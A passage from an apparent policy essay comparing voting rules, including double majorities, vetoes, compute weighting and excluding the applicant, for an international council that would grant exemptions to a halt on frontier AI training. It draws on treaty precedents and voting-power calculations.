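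The committee must seek consensus. If that fails, the rules of procedure published by UNEP require two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group. If all fourteen members vote, ten must agree, with at least four from each side. A proposal backed by all seven recipients and only three donors would therefore fail despite having ten votes. Any four donors or any four recipients can block a decision. Both group majorities have an effect in the committee, unlike in the full membership, because the two groups hold equal seats.

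UNEP's *Executive Committee* says the rule is meant to prevent either donors or recipients from dominating the fund. *The Multilateral Ozone Fund*, a study of how the institution learned from experience, calls the equal voting power "an almost revolutionary precedent in North-South relations". The committee appears never to have taken a vote, though. Members may sometimes have given way because they knew how a vote would go, but the outcomes don't show how the rule would work in a bitter dispute.

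The committee also has a much easier job than an AI council would, because it allocates money rather than granting exemptions. The Multilateral Fund pays for closing factories, converting them to other chemicals and training customs officers. By the end of 2003, donors had paid in nearly $1.6 billion, which supported about 4,600 projects in 134 countries, according to UNEP's *Evaluation of the financial mechanism of the Montreal Protocol* (2004). A committee that disagrees about a budget can compromise on the amount, or fund one project this year and another the next. An AI council would have to either allow a large training run or refuse it, although it could attach conditions to its approval.

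Donors also have some control outside the committee, because they can pay late. The 2004 evaluation found that 20 of the 51 donors owed money for the years since 1991, though donors as a whole had paid over 92% of what they had promised. Developing countries have some leverage too. If a developing country cannot meet its obligations because the money or technology has not arrived, it can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other parties cannot start compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting. The parties then decide what to do by double majority. This is a modest exemption, and developing countries probably could not have won it if the donors had not needed them in the treaty.

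### The American requests for methyl bromide

The best-known exemptions under the Protocol, those for methyl bromide, followed a different procedure. Growers inject this ozone-destroying gas into the soil before planting strawberries or tomatoes, to kill worms, fungi and weeds. In 1995 the developed countries agreed to halve their 1991 level of use by 2005, as *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* records. Two years later the parties changed this to a complete ban from 2005, with exemptions for uses they agreed were critical.

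All the parties decide on these exemptions at the Meeting of the Parties, where each state has one vote. In practice they decide by consensus, but if they can't reach one, they can decide by a two-thirds vote without separate majorities. An applicant has to show that losing the chemical would seriously disrupt a market and that growers have no workable alternative. Before the parties decide, a committee of technical experts examines each request crop by crop, and can recommend a smaller amount or say that it lacks the evidence to judge.

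In February 2003 the United States asked for 39% of its 1991 level for 2005 and 37% for 2006. The existing limit for developed countries was 30%, so the United States wanted to use more in the first year of the ban than it could produce or import in the year before. The European Union wanted to hold every country to 30%. The parties met in Nairobi that November, could not agree, and called the treaty's first special meeting.

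At that meeting, in Montreal in March 2004, the parties approved American use equal to 35% of the 1991 level but limited new production and imports to 30%. The rest had to come from stockpiles. American growers got most of what they wanted, and new production and imports stayed within the old limit, so both sides could claim success. In November 2004 the parties raised the approved use for 2005 to about 37%. They needed a second special meeting, in July 2005, to finish deciding the exemptions for 2006, which gave the United States about 32%.

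The United States therefore got most of what it asked for from a body in which it had one vote among nearly two hundred. The experts gave the other governments grounds to trim the requests, but much of the experts' information came from the applicants. American companies had about 13,000 tonnes in stock when the ban began, more than the exemption for 2005, and the US government at first treated that figure as confidential. An AI council would have the same difficulty with an applicant that said it needed a new training run but would not reveal what its existing models could do.

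The conditions were also hard to enforce. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, sued the US government for allowing new production while companies still had large stocks. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the group because it considered the parties' decisions political commitments that American courts could not enforce. If a government received a training exemption on condition that its developer stay within a compute limit, its courts might also be unable to enforce that condition unless the country's own law made it binding.

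The equal-vote system did much better over the longer run. Applicants had to justify their exemptions again for each year, and the experts' reviews became stricter as growers found substitutes. The amount approved for the United States fell to 21% of the 1991 level for 2008, 13% for 2010 and 4% for 2012. The last American exemption of this kind, for 2016, was under 1%. Each refusal or reduction mattered less to the applicant than the one before, because the applicant had less farming left to convert. An applicant for a training exemption might instead become harder to refuse over time, if each training run made the next one more valuable.

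The use of methyl bromide to treat cargo and packing crates, which keeps pests from crossing borders, has not declined in the same way. The ban does not cover this use, so governments can allow it without asking the other parties. The world still uses roughly 10,000 tonnes a year for this purpose, now nearly all the controlled use that remains. This use has outlasted the exemptions that the parties had to approve, much as scientific whaling continued under a ban on commercial whaling.

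Separate majorities would probably not have blocked the American requests. Every country that needed a critical-use exemption in 2005 was in the developed group, because developing countries had until 2015 to stop. The applicants included Australia, Canada, Japan and several EU members, which gave many states in that group a reason to be lenient. The developing countries would have judged the requests more independently. In AI, the other states in the developer group would be the applicant's rivals as well as its fellow applicants, and whether they were lenient would depend on whether they expected to train next.

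### Three other ways to count twice

Other bodies have built double majorities from contributions, industries or trade:

| Body | What it counts | What a decision normally needs |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 rule | Parties and consumption | Two thirds of votes cast and half of consumption |
| Montreal Protocol, 1990 rule | All parties and two groups | Two thirds of votes cast and a majority of each group |
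| Global Environment Facility | Member states and contributions | 60% of each |
| International Seabed Authority | Council members and four chambers | Two thirds of votes cast, with no chamber's majority opposed |
| International Cocoa Organization | Exporters' votes and importers' votes | Two thirds of each |

The Global Environment Facility is a fund that serves six environmental conventions, as the campaign group EIA (2025) notes. Its council normally works by consensus. If it votes, a proposal needs the support of 60% of the member states and of states that have given 60% of the money. Developing countries can easily block a decision in the first count, and the main donors can in the second. An AI agreement that counted computing power instead of contributions would resemble Rapkin and Strand's proposal for the International Monetary Fund, and would let the United States, but not China,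 block any exemption alone. Donors to a fund at least have a claim to this power, because the money is theirs.

The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, divides states by their interest in the outcome. Its council has 36 members. Four are major consumers or importers of the minerals, four are major investors in seabed mining, and four are major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land. Each of these groups forms a chamber, and the developing countries among the remaining members form a fourth. On most questions of substance, a proposal backed by two thirds of the council still fails if a majority of any chamber opposes it, so three exporters can block a decision that the other 33 members support.

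Applications to explore or mine have the opposite default. Once the authority's technical commission has recommended an application, the council must approve it unless two thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Two of the four investor states can save an application by supporting it, because the other two are not a majority of their chamber. The chambers were meant to protect minorities from harmful decisions, but here they protect the applicant. A similar clause in an AI agreement would let two supportive developer states push through a training run once a technical panel had approved it. Drafters who wanted separate majorities would need to require them only for approving a run.

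The United States has never joined the treaty behind the authority, partly because of the treaty's rules on seabed mining. Negotiators rewrote those rules in 1994 to satisfy the United States, and the chambers were part of that package. A group veto can make an agreement more attractive to a powerful state, but this one did not persuade the United States to join. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for mining in international waters under American law.

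Agreements on trade in a single commodity put buyers and sellers in separate voting groups. UNCTAD's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2026* (2026), which governments adopted in February 2026, gives exporting members 1,000 votes in total and importing members another 1,000. Within each group, a member's votes depend on how much cocoa it trades, with a minimum of 5. If members can't reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes in each group, not counting abstentions.

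Although the two groups have equal votes, the votes within each group are divided very unequally. Ordinary members may hold at most 400 votes, but the cap does not apply to the EU. The vote list in the Chinese edition, UNCTAD's *2026 年国际可可协定* (2026), gives Côte d'Ivoire 400 of the exporters' votes, enough to block a decision alone if everyone votes. Among importers, the EU has 947 votes, Russia 34 and Switzerland 19, so Russia and Switzerland have too few to change the result. An AI agreement that weighted votes by compute within the developer group could leave China, like Russia, with too few votes to affect its group's decisions.

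The cocoa treaty has an unusually careful exemption clause. The council can release a member from an obligation in exceptional circumstances, but it must state the conditions, the time limit and its reasons. A release needs a two-thirds majority among exporters and another among importers, so exporters cannot excuse one another without the importers' consent. If a proposal fails because three or fewer members on one side opposed it, the council votes again within 48 hours, which gives those members time to reconsider and the others time to press them.

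### Where to draw the line for AI

States with frontier developers are harder to identify than buyers and sellers of cocoa. The United States and China would qualify on almost any definition. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but an American owner, so Britain could claim a place in the developer group while the United States argued that the company counted as American. France has Mistral, but its models are well behind the leading ones. The size of the group would matter as much as which states were in it. If the United States and China were the only members, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. In a group of six, either could be outvoted.

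A numerical threshold would avoid some of these arguments, but it could group countries strangely. Under the Protocol's limit of 0.3 kilograms per person, China and India counted as developing countries even though their total consumption could become enormous. A limit on compute per person might also overlook large totals. The world had about 44 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, or roughly 5 for every thousand people. China, with a tenth of them, had about 3 per thousand. If the line were at the world average, China would vote with Kenya, and a small country that hosted a few large foreign data centers would vote with the United States. Total compute would be a better measure, and a record of training models near the frontier would be better still.

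States that can choose their own group may choose one that gives them fewer votes. Malaysia is one of the largest net importers of cocoa, because it processes beans from elsewhere, yet it is listed as an exporter with 5 votes. The cocoa treaty permits this for some countries that grow cocoa but import more than they export. As an importer, Malaysia would have had about 100 votes, judging by the treaty's trade figures. It may see its interests as those of a producer, but members also pay dues in proportion to their votes, so having fewer votes lowers its dues.

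An AI agreement would probably create the opposite temptation, for states to claim developer status. France or South Korea would have one vote among more than a hundred in the larger group, but might cast the deciding vote in a developer group of five. The United States might encourage allies to claim the status so that they outnumber China, and China might sponsor candidates of its own. Under the Montreal Protocol, countries that left the developing group gave up their claim to the fund's money, as Malta and Romania did around the time they joined the EU. An AI agreement could similarly make developer status less attractive by charging developer states higher dues and inspecting them more often.

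A halt would also affect which states could change groups. If membership in the developer group depended on the models a state had trained, other states could join only by winning an exemption, stealing a model or waiting for the halt to end. Membership would stay almost as it was on the day of signing, which would please the states already in the group. If membership depended on chips, states could join by buying enough of them, and the United States could influence which states joined by approving or refusing export licenses.

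The agreement would therefore need someone other than the two groups to assign members to them, perhaps the technical panel that ranked candidates for reserved seats. Changes should take effect only after any pending request has been decided, so that nobody could have an ally reclassified in time for a vote. The treaty would also have to say whether the EU was one member or 27. If France's developers qualified the whole bloc for the developer group and each country kept its vote, the EU would have a majority in that group however the United States and China voted.

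## Vetoes for the leading powers

An AI agreement could openly give the United States and China vetoes, as the UN Charter does for five states on the Security Council, instead of relying on group majorities. The Council has voted under that rule for eighty years. In 2002, the United States used its veto to win an exception for its own citizens.

### Nine votes and no permanent member against

The UN Security Council has five permanent members and ten elected ones. Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, any decision that is not procedural needs nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this requires all five to vote yes. But in 1946 the Council adopted a resolution although the Soviet Union had abstained. The Soviet delegate said this should set no precedent, yet members soon came to treat an abstention as concurrence, as Security Council Report's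 *The Veto* (2015) recounts. Now only a vote against by a permanent member counts as a veto, and in 2020 the Council adopted a resolution although four of the five had abstained.

This practice lets a government tolerate a decision without endorsing it. An American president might let a Chinese medical model go ahead but not want to be seen approving it. Under MIRI's draft, both governments must sign off on each run, so a government that stays silent blocks it.

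For elected members, abstaining has the same effect as voting no, because a proposal needs nine votes in favor. Any seven members can therefore defeat a proposal without a veto.

If members vote only yes or no, Coleman's measure puts a permanent member's power to prevent action at 100%, but its power to initiate action at under 3%, because four other states also have vetoes.

Article 27(3) also requires any Council member, permanent or elected, to abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, according to Security Council Report's *Obligatory Abstentions* (2014). The duty does not cover coercive measures such as sanctions, so a permanent member may veto sanctions against itself.

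Even within these limits, members have mostly stopped observing the rule. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) lists eight cases of compliance between 1946 and 1951, half of them by India, and cites a scholar who found 16 violations between 1952 and 1990. Argentina did comply in 1960, when the Council considered the transfer of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from Argentina to Israel.

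A government can avoid the duty to abstain by calling the matter a "situation" rather than a "dispute", or by denying that it is a party. The other permanent members have little reason to object, since they may want to vote on their own disputes later. When Russia vetoed a resolution about the planned referendum in Crimea in 2014, no Council member invoked the rule. Several governments have since circulated a General Assembly resolution urging compliance, but had not formally introduced it by September 2026, according to *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026). A duty to abstain would be easier to apply to training exemptions, because every request names an applicant.

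### The bargain of 1945

In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the Council could block a decision. The governments planning the UN wanted a body that could act more easily but could not act against them. At Yalta in February 1945, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed that only the permanent members would have vetoes.

When fifty governments met in San Francisco in the spring of 1945, some objected that the veto violated sovereign equality. Some also warned that naming permanent members in the Charter would make it hard for the UN to adapt as power shifted. Australia proposed removing the veto from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but its proposal lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, told the objectors that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but they would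 also have to report that they had torn up the Charter. He then tore up his own copy, as Security Council Report describes.

The objectors' warning about rigidity has proved correct. Britain and France last cast a veto in December 1989, yet both still have the right to use one. Removing that right would require a Charter amendment ratified by all five permanent members.

An AI agreement might go out of date much sooner, because the American lead over China is short. The drafters could make the vetoes lapse after, say, ten years unless two thirds of the members renewed them. The United States and China would probably resist this but might accept it if they could leave the agreement when their vetoes lapsed.

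### The Baruch Plan

Governments disagreed about the veto again a year later, over international control of atomic energy. On June 14, 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under it, an international authority would own or manage all atomic work that could lead to weapons, license safer uses and inspect every country. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

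Baruch's plan drew on a report by a group led by Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, and David Lilienthal, who ran a federal power company. Baruch also demanded swift and certain punishment of violators, with no veto to protect them. He proposed no other change to the veto.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty under which states would destroy their bombs within three months. He rejected any weakening of the veto. The Soviet government expected the United States and its friends to have a majority in the new authority, and it did not want to stop its bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. At the end of December, the commission backed the American approach by 10 votes to 0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution approving the commission's work in June 1948 and tested its first bomb in August 1949.

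The dispute over the veto probably did not cause the plan to fail. Stalin had ordered a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945, and may have been unwilling to accept any plan that stopped it. Acheson disliked the demand Baruch had added because he thought that only war could punish a great power, whatever the voting rule, and that the demand would make Soviet agreement even less likely.

The Soviet position did soften on one point. In December 1946 the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, said that the veto would not apply to the inspectors' daily work, but his government still insisted on it for punishment. An AI agreement could draw similar distinctions, because a veto has very different effects on different decisions:

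| What the veto covers | What happens if one power uses it |
|---|---|
| A training exemption | The run stays banned |
| A higher training threshold | The limit stays where it is |
| Penalties for breaking the halt | The violator goes unpunished |
| Renewal of the inspectors' mandate | Inspections end |

The agreement could therefore give the United States and China a veto over permissions, meaning exemptions and higher thresholds, but not over enforcement.

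Acheson's objection would still apply, since no vote can force a nuclear power to shut down a data center. But a formal finding of a violation could release the other members from their obligations to the violator and let them stop selling it chips. Getting both governments to agree is the harder problem, because each would probably want the same protection from punishment that the Soviet Union wanted in 1946.

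### A shield for American peacekeepers

The International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, was established on July 1, 2002. It can try citizens of states that have not joined, including Americans, for crimes committed on a member's territory. The United States wanted immunity for its peacekeepers. It had no vote in the court but could veto UN peacekeeping missions. In May 2002 it announced that it would oppose renewing any of these missions until it got the immunity, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *Compilation of documents on SC Res 1422 . 1487* (2016), a collection by campaigners for the court.

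On June 30, 2002, the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN police mission in Bosnia. Thirteen Security Council members voted in favor and Bulgaria abstained, according to a United Nations press release (2002). The American ambassador, John Negroponte, said his country's global responsibilities made it a special target for politicized prosecutions. France's ambassador replied that the United States could have withdrawn its 46 police officers from Bosnia instead. Britain's ambassador pointed out that the International Criminal Court would prosecute peacekeepers only if their own country was unwilling or unable to do so.

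The Council extended the mission twice for short periods while the talks continued (United Nations, 2002). Canada, which was not on the Council, objected to "sweeping exemptions" in a debate recorded by the United Nations. It suggested that the United States stay out of future missions or make its own agreements with host countries.

On July 12, 2002, all 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for the exception (*Security Council resolution 1422*, 2002). The resolution asked the International Criminal Court not to open cases for 12 months against peacekeepers from countries that had not joined it. The Council renewed the Bosnia mission the same day. Canada and Mexico openly criticized the outcome, according to Crimes of War (2002).

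The Council renewed the exception in June 2003 by 12 votes to 0, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In 2004 the United States asked for another year, shortly after photographs showed American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, urged the Council to refuse. So many members planned to abstain that the United States could not count on the nine votes it needed, even after it offered to make this renewal the last. It withdrew the request on June 23.

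The United States could not create an exception with its veto alone, so it threatened to end the mission in Bosnia, which the other members valued. Under an AI halt, a government with a veto over the inspectors' mandate could threaten to end inspections unless the others approved its training run. Allowing vetoes only on exemptions would remove most of this leverage. So would giving the inspectors a permanent mandate, since the threat over Bosnia worked only because the mission was about to expire.

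The other members defeated the 2004 request without a veto. Any seven of the ten elected members could have blocked it on their own by abstaining. The elected members had the same power in 2002, but all voted yes because refusing might have ended the Bosnia mission. Refusing had milder consequences in 2004, when the United States withdrew nine of its own people from two missions but blocked no missions.

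The 12-month limit also helped the opponents because it forced the United States to return for more votes. But the United States had other ways to get similar protection. In August 2003 the Council had given peacekeepers in Liberia protection with no end date, and the United States persuaded about 100 governments to promise not to hand over Americans to the court. An AI agreement would need to prevent an applicant who lost a renewal vote from getting the same permission from another body.

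### Recent vetoes and the debate rule

By April 7, 2026, the Soviet Union and Russia had cast 156 vetoes, the United States 94, Britain 30, China 22 and France 18, according to the *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Vetoes defeated seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. Many recent vetoes have protected the state that cast them or an ally. Russia has vetoed resolutions on its war in Ukraine, and the United States has vetoed resolutions on Israel's war in Gaza. Governments that use vetoes this way would probably use a veto over AI enforcement to protect themselves.

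The official count leaves out drafts that sponsors abandoned or weakened because they expected a veto. Weakening a draft may still not prevent a veto. On April 7, China and Russia vetoed a resolution on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz that its sponsors had repeatedly weakened in the hope that both would abstain (Lederer and Amiri, 2026, *Russia and China veto watered-down UN resolution*).

In September the same two states, Russia and China, vetoed an extension for the experts who monitor sanctions on Iran, although 11 members supported it (Anadolu, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*, 2026). On October 30 Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara that would have ended the UN mission there the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then got three votes in favor and one against, with 11 abstentions, so the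 United States did not need its veto (Lederer, *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*, 2026). The mission therefore expired the next day after 35 years, although both drafts would have extended it by at least six months.

Since April 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already holding an emergency session on the subject. Liechtenstein led the campaign for the rule, and France, Britain and the United States were among its sponsors. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It does not have to explain itself, but Security Council Report found that every such state had chosen to speak. The Assembly debated the Iran veto on October 1, 2026 (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)). It began debating the Western Sahara veto on November 10 and was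 due to resume on November 23, according to No te olvides del Sahara Occidental's *La Asamblea General de la ONU reanuda mañana el debate* (2026).

These debates cannot overturn a veto, and they show little sign of discouraging vetoes, which peaked in 2024, two years after the rule. They do make governments defend their votes in front of everyone else. An AI agreement should require a debate whenever the council approves an exemption, before training starts. If debates were held only after vetoes, two governments could approve each other's training runs without answering to the other members.

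### When two powers approve each other's runs

If the United States and China each held a veto, they could still agree to approve both countries' runs. Suppose each government values its own run at 6 units and expects to lose 4 from its rival's. Each would veto the other's run if it came up alone, but if they approve both, each gains 2 units. If each of the other 98 members would lose 1 unit from each run, those members would lose 196 units in total and have no way to object.

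The Security Council's members made a trade of this kind over UN membership, which requires the Council's recommendation. The Soviet Union vetoed many applicants friendly to the West, while the United States and its allies denied Soviet-backed applicants the votes they needed. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that a member could not make its consent to one applicant depend on the admission of another. Governments still linked the applications, and the UN admitted no new members between late 1950 and December 1955. Then the Council approved 16 countries together, some from each side.

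Most governments welcomed that deal, and it did little harm, but a deal over training runs could endanger every country outside it. A ban on linking exemption requests would probably not prevent such a deal, because the two governments could claim to have judged each request on its merits.

Mistrust might make the deal harder to reach. If the American run went first, the United States could gain a large lead and then veto China's, so China would probably insist that both runs start together. The other members would then probably notice the trade, but they would need votes to stop it.

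The Security Council's nine-vote rule offers some protection of this kind, because the five permanent members need votes from four elected members to pass anything. MIRI's two-member council has no equivalent. Drafters could instead take the 15-member council from the *If Anyone Builds It* draft, keep its ten-vote requirement and add American and Chinese vetoes. The two governments would then need votes from eight other members to approve a trade.

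| Rule for a council of 15 | Member | Power to prevent action | Power to initiate action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine votes, five vetoes (Security Council) | Permanent | 100% | 2.7% |
| | Elected | 9.9% | 0.3% |
| Ten votes, no vetoes | Any | 40% | 7% |
| Ten votes, two vetoes | United States or China | 100% | 7.8% |
| | Any other | 33% | 2.6% |

By these measures, adding the two vetoes would only slightly reduce the other members' power to refuse, from 40% to 33%. They would lose more of their power to approve, because either government could block a medical model that everyone else wanted. The members could deal with this by limiting the vetoes to general-purpose runs, if they could agree on which runs those were.

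Supporters of vetoes for the two leading powers, the United States and China, argue that no halt can work unless both take part. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They expect that the two countries together could bring nearly all others into an agreement, and that the agreement would be easier to adapt if few governments had to approve changes.

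But they also say that a halt by the United States and China without global enforcement would fail once the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years. The two countries therefore need the other states' cooperation, which gives those states some leverage to ask for votes in return.

A veto also does not guarantee that a powerful state will join. The United States would have had a permanent seat and a veto on the Council of the League of Nations, but the Senate still refused to approve membership. A veto over Chinese exemptions would let an American president promise the Senate that no Chinese training run could go ahead without American consent. That promise would hold even if exemptions also needed eight other votes. The president could not promise that an American run would be approved, but no government should expect that guarantee from a halt.

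## One request counted under each rule

In this example, an agreement has ten members. The United States hosts 75% of their computing power, China hosts 15%, and eight other states host 1.25% each. These shares are illustrative, but the top two are close to what Epoch AI found for large chip clusters in May 2025. The eight other states are "small" only in computing power and might have large populations.

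The United States asks for an exemption for a general-purpose run. Three small states support the request, and China and the other five small states oppose it. The result depends on the voting rule:

| Rule | Support for the request | Support needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state | 4 votes | 7 of 10 | Fails |
| Compute weights, simple majority | 78.75% | More than 50% | Passes |
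| Compute weights, two thirds | 78.75% | 66.7% | Passes |
| Compute weights, 85% | 78.75% | At least 85% | Fails |
| Half equal, half compute, simple majority | 59.4% | More than 50% | Passes |
| Half equal, half compute, two thirds | 59.4% | 66.7% | Fails |
| Separate majorities | 1 of 2 developer states, 3 of 8 others | 2 and 5 | Fails |

In the mixed system, each state gets 5% of the votes from the equal half, plus half its share of compute. The United States therefore has 42.5%, China 12.5% and each small state 5.625%.

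### Counting the deciding votes

Ten states can divide into supporters and opponents in 1,024 ways. To compute a state's Banzhaf index, we count the combinations in which that state's support is essential.

With equal votes, a state is essential when exactly six of the other nine join it. There are 84 ways to choose six states from nine, so each state has 84 of the 840 deciding votes, or 10%.

If votes are weighted by compute, the United States can reach a simple or two-thirds majority alone, since the other nine states together have only 25% of the votes. It is essential to all 512 combinations that include it, and no other state is essential to any. The nine would be like Luxembourg in the Council of the European Communities from 1958 to 1972, which Petróczy cites as a famous case of votes without influence. Luxembourg had one vote, each of the other five members had two or four, and a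 decision needed 12 of the 17. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have changed the result.

Under the 85% rule, the United States and China can win together whatever the eight small states do. Each small state can join or stay out, which gives 256 winning combinations. The United States can also win without China if all eight small states join it, because 75% plus 10% is exactly 85%. The United States is essential to all 257 winning combinations. China is essential to 255, because the United States doesn't need it when all eight small states join. Each small state is essential only to the one combination without China. These counts add up to 257 + 255 + 8 = 520, which gives the United States 49.4% of the power, China 49.0% and each small state 0.2%.

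That 0.2% depends on the words "at least". If the treaty required *more than* 85%, the United States and the eight small states would fall just short. China would then have a veto, and the small states would have no power.

Under the mixed system with a simple majority, the United States is essential when its supporters among the other nine states have more than 7.5% of the votes but no more than 50%. Those nine states can form 512 combinations, including the empty one. Nine combinations have too few votes even with the United States (the empty one and each small state alone), and another nine have a majority without it (China with seven or all eight small states). The United States is essential in the remaining 494.

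China is essential in 18 cases. It can complete a majority by joining the United States alone (1 case), the United States and one small state (8), seven small states (8) or all eight (1). Each small state is essential in 14 cases, when it joins the United States and one other small state (7) or China and six other small states (7). With the United States' 494 cases, the total is 494 + 18 + (8 × 14) = 624.

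The United States therefore has 79.2% of the voting power with 42.5% of the votes. China has 2.9% of the power and each small state has 2.2%. China would have more than twice as many votes as a small state but only about 1.3 times as much power.

With a two-thirds threshold, the United States needs China and at least three small states under the mixed system, or at least five small states without China. The United States is essential to all 312 winning combinations. China is essential to 126, in which the United States also has three or four small states on its side. Each small state is essential to 56, of which 21 include the United States, China and two other small states, and 35 include the United States and four other small states but not China. The American share of the power falls from 79.2% to 35.2%, although its weight has not changed.

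Separate majorities require the votes of both developer states, the United States and China, and at least five of the other eight. Five or more states can be chosen from eight in 93 ways, and both developer states are essential in each. A small state is essential when exactly four of the other seven small states agree, which happens in 35 ways. The total number of essential votes is 93 + 93 + (8 × 35) = 466.

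| Rule | United States | China | Each small state | Combinations that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, seven of ten | 10% | 10% | 10% | 17% |
| Compute weights, simple majority or two thirds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Compute weights, 85% | 49.4% | 49.0% | 0.2% | 25% |
| Half and half, simple majority | 79.2% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 50% |
| Half and half, two thirds | 35.2% | 14.2% | 6.3% | 30% |
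| Separate majorities | 20.0% | 20.0% | 7.5% | 9% |

The last column gives the share of all possible combinations of votes that would pass a proposal, which Coleman called the power of a body to act. By this measure, requiring separate majorities makes approval hardest.

### When a third state has a developer

With only two developer states, requiring separate majorities has the same effect as requiring seven of ten votes and giving the United States and China vetoes. Under either rule, a request needs the two powers and five other members. This equivalence depends on the size of the council and the number of votes required. In a 15-member council that required ten votes and gave the same two states vetoes, eight of the other thirteen members would have to agree, while separate majorities would require only seven.

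Suppose one of the three small states that support the American request gains a frontier developer of its own. The developer group then has three members and a majority is two, so the United States and the new developer can outvote China. The other group has seven members and needs four votes. Two of those seven already support the request, so the United States needs two more. If the members had chosen seven votes and two vetoes instead, the United States would still need China as well as those two.

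A majority of the three developer states can form in four ways and a majority of the other seven states in 64, so 256 combinations of votes can pass a request. Each developer state's vote is essential to 128 of these combinations, and each other state's to 80. That makes 944 deciding votes in total, of which each developer state has 13.6% and each other state has 8.5%. China could defeat every request when the developer group had two members, but with three members its opposition defeats only two thirds of the combinations that would pass with its support. If China signed because it thought separate majorities gave it a veto, it would lose that veto as soon as a third state joined the developer group.

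### Leaving out the applicant

If an agreement barred the United States from voting on its own request, it would also have to say whether the required majority should shrink. The European Union has settled this for Article 7, its procedure for suspending the voting rights of a member that seriously and persistently violates the Union's values. Under Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), the accused state does not vote and is not counted when the majority is calculated. The warning stage needs four fifths of the members, so excluding the accused state lowers the requirement from 22 of 27 members to 21 of 26.

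This adjustment is essential when votes are weighted by compute. Without it, an American request would need half of *all* the votes and could never pass, because the other nine states have only 25% between them. With it, China has 60% of the remaining votes on an American request, and each small state has 5%.

The American request fails under every rule once the United States cannot vote. How much more support it would need varies a lot:

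| Rule | Others needed if the United States votes | Others needed if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two thirds | Any six | Any six |
| Compute weights, simple majority | Nobody | China |
| Compute weights, two thirds | Nobody | China and two small states |
| Compute weights, 85% | China, or all eight small states | China and five small states |
| Half and half, simple majority | China, or two small states | China and three small states, or six small states |
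| Separate majorities | China and five small states | China and five small states |

With equal votes, excluding the applicant changes nothing here. The United States needs six other votes either way, because two thirds of ten rounds up to seven, including its own vote, and two thirds of nine is six. If the treaty kept the number at seven, the United States would need one more supporter. With compute weights and a simple majority, excluding the United States would give all its power to China, its main rival. China would then decide the request alone, which is hardly more impartial than letting the applicant decide it.

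The legal scholar Valentin Jeutner objects to excluding the votes of interested states in political bodies. His *Judicial imperialism and the PCIJ’s interpretation of the 1923 Treaty of Lausanne* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2019) criticizes the Permanent Court of International Justice's 1925 advice that the League of Nations Council should not count the British and Turkish votes on Iraq's border. He argues that the rule against judging one's own case exists to keep judges impartial, but the Council's members were political representatives. If political bodies applied the rule, they could never count the votes of the states affected by a decision.

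For training exemptions, this objection has a fairly good answer. Only the applicant is asking to be released from a promise it made to the others, and that is enough reason for the treaty to exclude it from the vote. Excluding every affected state would leave nobody to vote, because a dangerous run affects them all.

Jeutner also blames the court's advice for Turkey's withdrawal from the proceedings and for delaying its efforts to join the League by almost ten years. This is more worrying for the drafters than his other point, because a powerful applicant might walk out in the same way. Turkey still accepted the Council's border, with a slight change, in a treaty it signed with Britain in June 1926.

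Somebody must also decide which states count as applicants, especially if an American company trains its model in another member's data center. The UN faced a similar question in 1946. A US State Department paper argued that year that if members challenged a state's right to vote in a dispute, the Security Council's chair should rule on the challenge, and the Council could overrule the chair by a procedural vote.

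That procedure could be abused in an AI agreement. Suppose five of the nine remaining states supported the American run, one short of the six they needed. By a simple majority, those five could rule that China and one other opponent also had an interest in the matter, and then win with five votes out of seven. An independent panel should make these rulings before anyone knows how the vote will go.

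### When the two powers trade support

Excluding the applicant from the vote does not stop another state from protecting it. In January 2016, Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán announced that Hungary would block any sanctions on Poland under Article 7. Sanctions require every member except the accused to agree that a serious breach exists, so Hungary alone could block them. The European Parliament began proceedings against Hungary in 2018, and Nguyen (2025) attributes the deadlock in that case partly to Poland, which sided with Hungary until October 2023. The case was still stalled in April 2026, according to *Passerelles, Article 7, coffee breaks* (Kiorri, 2026).

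Suppose the United States and China make the same kind of deal over training runs, and the same three small states support both requests. If applicants can vote, five states vote for each request and five small states vote against it. Both requests fail under equal votes, which require seven, and under separate majorities, because only three of the eight small states agree. They pass under every version of compute weighting, including the 85% rule, because the five states in favor have 93.75% of the vote. They also pass under the mixed system, with 71.9%, even if it requires two thirds.

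Barring each applicant from its own vote breaks up some of these deals:

| Rule | American request, with China in favor | Chinese request, with the United States in favor |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per state, two thirds | 4 of 9: fails | 4 of 9: fails |
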